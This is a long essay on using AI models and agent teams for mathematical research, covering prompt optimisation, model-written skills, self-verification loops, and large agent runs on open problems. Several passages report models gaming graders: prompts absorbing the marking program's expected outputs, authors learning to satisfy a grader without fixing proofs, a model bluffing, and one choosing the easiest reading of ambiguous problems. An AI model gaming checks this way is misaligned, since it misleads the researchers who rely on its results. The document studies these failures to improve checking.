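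Even when tasks do have scores, a few scores are weak evidence of a prompt's quality. Suppose a prompt solves each task with a probability of 50%, and a revision makes no difference. On three tasks, the revision will still beat the original 34% of the time, if the runs are independent. A useful revision that raises the probability to 60% will beat it 44% of the time. Step 5 therefore lets through many useless changes and rejects more than half of the useful ones, so GEPA needs the larger selection set, which had 45 problems for AIME. Even on a set of that size, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about seven points, and choosing the best of many prompts favours those that scored well by luck.

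Training on more tasks doesn't always help, however. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts did about as well as unoptimised ones. Its own method did better by training on as few as one, two or four tasks selected by a filter. This may be because most tasks in a mixed set add noise, while scores on a few change clearly with the prompt. If every attempt at an open problem fails, its score stays the same whatever the prompt.

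The cost would also be prohibitive. Optimising GPT-4.1 mini's prompts for all six benchmarks cost $86. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem in the second First Proof batch. At that price, the 1,839 rollouts that GEPA used for AIME would cost more than $21,000, excluding referees' fees for marking the proofs.

One way round the missing score is to choose a problem where partial success can be measured. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that score well. One of its problems was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping, and it raised the record from 592 to 593. Every valid arrangement can be scored by its number of spheres, even if nobody knows the maximum. A partial proof of the cycle double cover conjecture can't be scored this way, because a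 single missing lemma can be as hard as the whole problem.

AlphaEvolve can also improve its own prompts in this way. In an optional step, a model suggests instructions and background for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve selects among these much as it selects among programs. Novikov and colleagues tested this step on only one task, a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, by switching it off. They report that results became significantly worse, averaged over several targets with three runs each. They show this only as curves and don't state the size of the effect. They also suggest that the step might let AlphaEvolve do better than it could with a human prompter, but the test didn't include one.

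When an attempt at a problem can only succeed or fail, a researcher could optimise the prompt on similar problems that are already solved. It is uncertain whether that prompt would also help on the unsolved problem. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, but they tested the second model on the same kinds of task. A researcher could also have a model grade unfinished proofs. The optimiser would then favour prompts that lead to proofs the grader scores highly, but model graders still miss many errors.

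### When agents write their own instructions

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested instruction files with four coding agents. The agents fixed bugs and added features in Python projects, with 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less well-known ones. Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's recommended command. On the tasks from less well-known projects, the agents also worked with files written by the projects' developers.

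The model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, which could also be chance. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The clearest effect was that the model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets.

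The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular tool for installing packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but did not solve more tasks. Using a stronger model to write the files didn't reliably help either. The success rate rose by 2 points on one set and fell by 3 on the other.

The gap between human and model authors was much larger for skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks from fields such as engineering, finance and natural science. Human contributors supplied one set of skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a specific task. For the other set, a model read each task and wrote a skill without solving the task. In a second session, a model tried to solve the task with that skill, without seeing the reasoning from the first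 session. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | No skill | Model-written skill | Human-curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with model-written skills than with none, and the reasons are only partly clear. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs with extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. But an unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, so this can't explain why both agents lost more than 11 points. With Claude Code, the session that wrote the skill shared a workspace with the session that did the task, and writing the skill sometimes used up time meant for the task. In one run, the skill-writing session produced a correct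 answer but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task.

The size of the loss is also unsettled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, quotes an earlier SkillsBench result in which model-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model, but rarely became more accurate, so getting agents to open the skills is not enough.

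*SkillGenBench* (2026) objects that SkillsBench has the model write a skill for one known task and use it immediately, although skills are meant to be reused. This matters less for someone working on an open problem, who also wants a prompt for one known task. A more serious limitation is that in SkillsBench, and in most uses of AGENTS.md, the model wrote its instructions before anyone had attempted the task. Notes written after a failed session can record what went wrong, but neither experiment tested such notes.

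Feedback seems to improve the instructions a model writes. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a program that revises skills against a score. Agents solved 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks with the optimised skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills, and 42.9% with skills the model wrote for itself without optimisation. A model can therefore write better instructions than a human, at least for tasks where a program can check whether the instructions worked and give the model the result.

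### Research results with model-written prompts

Few research results come with a clear statement that a model wrote the prompt. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, discloses that generative AI helped write the prompts but doesn't separate the model's wording from the researchers'.

A model may have written the prompt for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known AI results in mathematics. Alon and Bloom (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, say that an internal OpenAI model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) says that, according to OpenAI's paper, a model also generated the prompt. This account is second-hand, and the commenter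 doesn't say what the person asked for or whether anyone edited the prompt.

Many reports contain too little detail to settle such questions. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) reviews recent AI-assisted results in information theory. The public account of one counterexample, related to a conjecture about Gaussian distributions, doesn't establish whether the model found it after a direct prompt or a longer exchange. For another result, the researchers name three models but don't describe what each one did. Model-written prompts may therefore be more common in research than the documented cases suggest.

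### How a model-written prompt goes wrong

A model that rewrites a problem can accidentally make it easier. The SkillsBench experiment could not show this because the task text stayed the same. AlphaEvolve is partly protected because it can't change the function that scores its solutions, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains. A prompt for a proof has no such safeguard, but one warning sign is a proof that never uses one of the conditions in the original statement. Sometimes the condition is unnecessary, but often the rewritten problem has left it out.

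False background claims are harder to notice because they can look like expertise. In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to compute the mass of a scanned object. The model-written skill included a warning that the measurements were in millimetres and a script to convert them. Both agents that received the skill ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated skill for the same task included a warning against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens the example. It still shows that a confident sentence near the top of a model-written prompt can determine the result of the whole run.

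A model may also write its preferred method into the prompt, which can do harm even when the method is good. Some human-curated skills in SkillsBench lowered scores because a general recipe replaced a better strategy the agent would have found on its own; on an exam-scheduling task, the loss was 7.4 points. With 64 subagents, one sentence suggesting a method would push all of them towards it. If their first reports all begin with the same method, the prompt is the first place to look for the cause.

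Prompts also tend to grow as models revise them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that a GEPA prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the new text was lessons about individual tasks, including exact file paths and, in some cases, the output that the marking program checked for. Such a prompt can score well on the tasks used to develop it because it contains their answers. In a similar case from SkillsBench, a model-written skill helped the agent succeed by listing the labels that the marking program checked for.

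Irrelevant text in a prompt can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would make a model fail without changing the task. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder for the final answer instead of an answer, so the model had apparently misread the formatting instruction. Ordinary padding probably does far less harm than these additions, which were the worst case found by a deliberate search. In SkillsBench, human-curated skills with short or medium-length instructions raised scores by about 20 points, while the longest ones raised them by 0.7, though that group included only five tasks.

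### Checking a draft

The following routine is for a single important prompt, where an hour of checking is a small addition to the run. It is based on the failures described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write the problem statement yourself and keep it out of the model's hands. Let the model draft the rest, then paste your statement in unchanged.
2. Mark every sentence the model added as a definition, a fact, a suggested method or an instruction.
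3. Test each definition on small cases with known answers. Find a source for each fact, or delete it.
4. Delete suggested methods, or give each to only a few of the agents.
5. For each instruction, name the mistake it should prevent. If you can't think of one, cut it.
6. Give the prompt to a fresh session and ask what would count as a solution and what would not. Compare the answer with your own statement.
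7. Save the original request, the model's draft and your final version, so that others can see who wrote what.

A lead agent writes too many prompts for a person to check this way. The main prompt can instead require the agent to copy the problem statement word for word into every subagent's prompt, and the scaffold can check that it did. A sample of the first-round prompts is enough to show whether the agent is adding facts or favouring a method.

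The example below is illustrative: both versions are invented. The person has asked for a proof that for every whole number *n* greater than 1, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions 1/*x*, 1/*y* and 1/*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus made this conjecture in 1948. A model turns the request into this draft:

> You are a world-leading number theorist working on the celebrated Erdős–Straus conjecture, which has fascinated generations of mathematicians. Prove that for every integer n > 1 there are integers x, y and z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. By a standard reduction, it is enough to treat primes of the form 4k − 1. The most promising approach is to find a formula for each class of remainders until the formulas cover every n. Be rigorous, thorough and creative.

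The draft has dropped the word "positive", and the problem is easy without it. If *n* = 4*k* + 1, then 4/*n* = 1/(2*k*) + 1/(2*k*) − 1/(*kn*), and the remaining cases have similar formulas. The reduction is also wrong. For *n* = 4*k* − 1, changing the minus sign in that formula to a plus gives a solution in positive numbers, so the draft sends the agents to primes that need no further work instead of the hard ones. The recommended approach can't succeed on its own, because Louis Mordell showed in the 1960s that formulas of this kind can't cover every class of remainders. The first and last sentences of the draft add nothing useful.

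After checking, the prompt might read:

> Prove that for every integer n > 1 there are positive integers x, y and z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, or prove that some n has no such x, y and z. The integers x, y and z need not be different. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Neither a proof for almost all n nor a computer check up to a limit counts as a solution. Cite a source for every published result you use. If you do not find a solution, state the strongest result you have proved and exactly what is missing.

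## Running the work in stages: attempt, check, revise, divide

Even with a good prompt, a model's first answer to a hard problem is often wrong or incomplete. A staged workflow adds sessions in which the model looks for flaws, repairs them or hands part of the work to other agents. The simplest version needs one model and two prompts, while OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Every version depends on how well the checking works.

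### One model as author and grader

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran such a loop on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They tried it with three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In each case a single model wrote the proofs and graded them, without web search or code. The loop has six steps:

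1. The model attempts the problem. The prompt puts rigour above a correct final answer and asks for a proven partial result if the model can't find a full solution.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. A second prompt tells the model to act as a grader. It goes through the proof step by step and lists the faults in a bug report, but must not fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
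5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks out of five. It rejects a proof if serious faults keep appearing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens for its hidden reasoning, and it nearly always used them up on the first draft. Step 2, the review, is partly a way around this limit because it gives the model the same number of tokens again.

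The grading prompt separates critical errors from gaps in justification. After a critical error, the grader skips everything that depends on it but still checks the independent parts. After a gap, it treats the step as true and continues checking. One report can therefore cover most of a proof, and the model can repair several faults in one revision.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7%, which would fit 36 of the contest's 42 points, but five out of six is 83.3%. They compare this with an evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the most promising one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

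The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" until it produced a solution, so the two sides may have used very different amounts of computation. MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students held after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5% and the model alone 57.7%. This is better evidence because outsiders ran the test, though the loop again used more computation than a single answer.

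In the first experiments, the prompt suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. The loop later solved both problems without these hints but needed more computation.

All three models failed on Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a large grid except for one square in each row and column. Gemini's answer was 4,048 tiles, based on the false premise that every tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares. The correct answer is 2,112. A newer Google model has since solved the problem with simple prompting and a very large budget, but the solution had been public for six months by then.

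Contest problems resemble research in that a solution needs a complete proof, but they are easier for the loop because they are clearly stated and have known solutions that take only a few pages of school-level mathematics. The results show that a model can find and repair many faults in its own drafts, but not whether it would find the idea that an open problem needs, or whether its grading would be reliable on an argument that draws on specialist literature.

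### What a passed check is worth

A verifier's acceptances become less trustworthy as problems get harder, even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer of the attempts are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 attempts (5%) are correct, it accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted proofs are correct. That figure would be 79% if 30% of the attempts were correct, as might happen on a contest, and 8% if 1% were correct.

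Repeated checks can make accepted proofs much more reliable. If a proof has to pass three independent checks, about 36 of the 50 correct proofs get through (50 × 0.9³), along with about one of the 950 wrong ones (950 × 0.1³). About 97% of the accepted proofs are then correct, but the checks also reject 27% of the correct ones.

Checks are independent if a wrong proof that has passed one is no more likely than any other wrong proof to pass the next. Three checks by one model don't meet this condition. A second reading may catch some oversights, but others come from what the model learned in training. If it learned a theorem without one of the conditions, it may accept a misuse of the theorem every time. Because the same model writes the proofs, it is also likely to make this mistake in them.

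The table shows what happens if half of the wrong proofs that pass one check contain an error the model never detects. The other figures are unchanged.

| Checks a proof must pass | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct, independent checks | Accepted proofs that are correct, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 27% | 97% | 43% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 38% |

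When the checks share blind spots, going from three checks to five makes the accepted proofs less reliable, because the extra checks reject more correct proofs but hardly any more wrong ones.

Huang and Yang say that their grader seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. This is an impression from long use, and they didn't measure error rates. Nobody appears to have measured how often repeated checks by one model share a mistake on research-level proofs, so the second column of percentages for accepted proofs is only an illustration.

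Repeated revision also gives a wrong proof more chances to pass. If a proof stays wrong throughout and has a 10% chance of passing each check, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. The bug reports also show the author what the grader objects to, so the author may learn to satisfy the grader without fixing the mathematics. Requiring five passes in a row reduces the risk of a lucky pass, but it doesn't help if the grader consistently misses the same error. A sensible precaution is to keep one checker, preferably a different model, out of the loop and use it only on the final version.

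Giving checkers different tasks also makes their checks less alike. *OSVerify*, a checking agent described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), uses one agent to propose errors and another to decide whether they are real. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has the checker break a proof into structured records, step by step. No program tests whether the checker fills in the records correctly, but trying to fill them in is reportedly enough to expose hidden flaws. Testing a lemma on small cases with a computer is another kind of check, because it doesn't depend on whether the argument sounds convincing.

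### Aletheia on open problems

Google DeepMind built a similar loop for research called Aletheia, described by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. It works in ordinary mathematical language and runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier examines it and a Reviser repairs it. The cycle ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

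The Verifier sees the finished solution but not the hidden working behind it. Feng and colleagues observed that the model then recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing when it has no answer, or that a long stretch of working may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Either would be a reason to start each check in a fresh session.

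Aletheia can also search the web. Without search, the model often invented papers. Access to search alone didn't stop this, but training the model to use search greatly reduced it. The remaining errors were harder to spot. In one answer, Aletheia cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. Running Python code made little difference to calculation errors.

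Accepted answers were less reliable on harder problems, as expected from the arithmetic. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which scored 98.3%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and just over 82% of those answers were correct. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them as right or wrong; 137 were fundamentally flawed, and the other 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. The Erdős run used a weaker base model than the best benchmark results, so the harder problems account for only part of the drop.

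Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. When a statement was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. A verifier that accepts the same reading won't catch the mistake, and neither would Lean if someone formalised that reading. The work therefore needs a separate stage, before the model attempts a proof, in which a person or another model compares the proposed reading with the original source.

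That left 13 useful answers. In five, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution, and in four it rediscovered a known one. It found new solutions to only four of the 700 problems, two full and two partial, and Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper on its own. The run took a week, and mathematicians then spent nearly two more weeks narrowing the candidates before the experts began their detailed review.

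Aletheia did better on some problems that mathematicians chose for it. Without human help on the mathematics, it calculated eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, using methods from another field that the mathematicians who had posed the question didn't know. In a project on arrangements of particles on a network, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and two mathematicians worked out the rigorous proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with six of the ten problems in the first batch of First Proof. Abouzaid and colleagues didn't grade that batch.

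Two comparisons help separate the effect of the loop from that of the model. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems to Deep Think alone, with the same base model and about twice the computation, and it solved eight. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the 13 are the problems on which it had already succeeded, and a second run of Aletheia might have missed some too. The benchmark comparison is fairer, since nobody chose those problems by their outcome. On the benchmark, Aletheia beat Deep Think at every level of computation tested with the same base model.

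*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a more recent case, in which a team of agents called Pharos, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry after 20 hours of autonomous work. GPT-6 Astra had not found one when guided by an expert. This suggests that organising the work can matter more than some kinds of human guidance, though we can't tell from one problem whether the organisation or the 20 hours of computing made the difference.

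### One model proposes, another proves

In February 2026, physicists and OpenAI divided a problem by type of work. The problem concerned the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely a given interaction is. By the usual argument, the simplest contribution to an amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity (one of two possible spin orientations) and all the others have positive helicity. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

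OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes a result reached in stages. The physicists first calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six particles, and the formulas grew from one term for three particles to 32 for six. GPT-5.2 Pro found much simpler versions for a restricted set of momenta and guessed a formula for any number of particles. An internal OpenAI model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and several other known constraints.

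The proof was necessary because a pattern that holds in a few cases can fail in others. For example, joining one to five points on a circle with straight lines divides the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. The gluon problem suited this division of work unusually well because anyone could test a guess against the cases worked out by hand, and the recursion gave a check that didn't depend on a model's judgement.

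The second stage is less clear as evidence about scaffolds. Guevara and colleagues call the model that wrote the proof "a new internal OpenAI model", while OpenAI calls it a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2. These descriptions leave open whether the proof needed a stronger model or only a better scaffold. OpenAI also doesn't say whether this model had seen the guess before it arrived at the same formula.

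*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) reviews the usual argument that such amplitudes are zero and notes the new ones as an exception.

Models from different companies can also divide the work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof about a model of charged particles, Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean code, and Lean checked the code. Gemini was excellent at the initial proof but of little use as an adviser afterwards, because Claude could usually handle the remaining mathematics.

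### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a system of agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

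OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the prize problems. It used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and assigned groups of agents to every prize problem still open, along with some easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions of the problem requiring a proof that flows stay smooth, and others received versions requiring a disproof.

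The first success came on one of the easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, proved that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the solution had received one of these prompts. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

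The scale is far beyond what most researchers could try. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, as many as GPT-5.5 Pro would use in 2.8 million attempts at a First Proof problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The other problems, including Euler, took another 170 billion tokens.

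OpenAI calls the result the work of its system, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. People chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when groups should share ideas. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from this run whether 1,000 agents would have been enough or whether the exchange of ideas was essential.

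The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November.

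### The Riemann hypothesis and what its record leaves out

On the same day, 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line, which implies a very precise estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size.

Little is public about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note, whose timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with a central step, a chain of constructions called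 theta lifts whose length grows as the square root of the length of the sum over primes. But this account omits the prompts and the number of agents, and Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed the computing power either. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and Claude can do together, but nobody can copy the workflow without these details.

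The checking, by contrast, is public. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. No team of referees could have read a draft that long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

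Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that several checkers are used because a bug in one will hopefully not be in another. Separately written checkers are much closer to independent than three runs of one model. They are also fast. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

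Anthropic has published more about the workflow of an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, in August 2026. That attempt didn't settle the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it produced a new result. A lead Claude agent wrote instructions for subagents, assigning each a route to explore. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the annotated transcript of one subagent, which worked for three and a half hours. The subagent found that its assigned route yielded nothing, then turned the same mathematical object around and reached its claim by a route the lead agent hadn't suggested. If the instructions had confined it to the assigned route, it could have reported only that the route failed.

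### Choosing a design

Whether to work in sequence or in parallel depends on what usually goes wrong. Suppose one attempt in five starts from an approach that can work, and such an attempt takes four sessions to revise into a proof. With a budget of 20 sessions, a single long chain succeeds 20% of the time, because it keeps its first approach. Five separate chains of four sessions succeed 67% of the time. Twenty single sessions never succeed. A researcher won't know these numbers in advance, but a few trial runs can show whether the drafts keep improving or keep failing for the same basic reason.

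Dividing a proof into lemmas is a different kind of parallel work, and it is safest when people already know how the proof goes. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. They used Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026) helped build. According to Anthropic, the unit of work was a card with one statement, placed in a graph showing which statements depend on which, and an accepted proof was added to its card. Anthropic says the agents proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days and the final proof uses 29,500 of them, which leaves less than 3% unused. On an open problem, nobody knows in advance which lemmas the proof will need, so agents can spend days on ones that lead nowhere.

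Agents that share notes save each other work but also spread their mistakes. *Turing Agent* (2026) compares several designs. In one system, Danus, a model must approve each fact before it enters a shared graph. Ansatz, a similar system, also stores plans and counterexamples. The approving model misses some errors, and these accumulate. If each entry has a 97% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 entries behind a proof are correct is only 54%. Each entry should therefore include its proof and list the entries it uses, so that agents can trace what to withdraw when one turns out to be false.

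Continuing an old session preserves the details of the work, including the reasons for each choice, but it also preserves the wrong turns. A fresh session is usually better for checking, for the reasons Aletheia's designers give. For revision, a compromise is to start a fresh session with selected notes. RMA, a system that does this, stores old versions of the proof, unresolved issues and records of the literature, and prepares separate material for each task.

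Model verifiers suit the search itself because they are cheap to run and can assess rough ideas. Lean suits the final proof and the parts that everything else depends on. When the statements are already formal, Lean can also check each attempt and guide the revisions. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a program that did this with Coq, another proof checker. One agent wrote a proof, Coq returned an error message, and a second agent used it to repair the proof. The program proved all 4,257 of its target software lemmas in about 380 hours, or roughly five minutes each. The loop worked because Coq reported every failure precisely and correctly, which a model grader can't be relied on to do.

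A stopping rule should cover three situations. The first is success, judged by an acceptance test the user sets in advance. The second is a part that isn't working. The software-verification program limits attempts per lemma so that one hard lemma can't use up the whole budget. The third is evidence that the effort belongs elsewhere. When the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look most promising, OpenAI moved its agents to that problem instead of letting every group run to the end.

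### When many agents fail together

A team of agents can in effect make only one attempt, usually because they all adopt the same attractive but mistaken reduction. If all 10,000 agents rely on a reduction that has a 50% chance of being sound, the team has at most a 50% chance of success. If four groups use four unrelated reductions with the same odds, the chance that at least one is sound is 94%.

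This is why OpenAI kept agents apart at first in both the cycle double cover and Navier–Stokes runs. It is reasonable to let a group share its approach once it has written out the hardest step. Before then, other groups would mostly be copying an untested expectation that the approach will work.

Revision can lock a single agent into a bad approach in the same way. A bug report lists faults in the current proof, so the natural response is to patch them one by one. If the same gap reappears in different words after two or three revisions, a new attempt that must avoid the disputed step is probably a better use of the budget than another patch.

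The opposite failure is to abandon an approach too soon. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic kept a register of routes with short verdicts. One entry, on a tower of theta lifts, was marked "no escape". The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November uses a chain of theta lifts. The two approaches may share little beyond that tool, but an agent that read only the verdict could easily have ruled out both. Listing the variations already tried, as the skeleton prompt requires, reduces this risk.

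## When a short prompt and repeated encouragement are enough

Runs with thousands of agents are the exception, even at OpenAI. On 6 October 2026 the company published results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Other results have come from a few lines typed into ChatGPT, or from a researcher who kept telling Claude to look for something harder. These cases are evidence against needing long prompts and large scaffolds. In several of them, though, people or the model itself later supplied what a long prompt would have contained.

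### One agent and one prompt

The October results came from an internal model that OpenAI had also used on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, a subscription that anyone can buy. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, at least 6,500 times their estimate for an average October result.

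Most attempts failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The company published something on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The results cover 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems.

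The failed attempts also cost money. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. The true figure may be quite different, because OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results, and the model may have spent more or less time on the problems it failed to solve.

A single prompt can be long, like the 700-word one for the cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI published the wording for only ten of the October results, so we don't know whether the other prompts were short. The use of a single agent is more informative. Nearly half of the cycle double cover prompt organises a team and its checks, whereas the October model solved a couple of hundred open problems without any instructions for managing a team.

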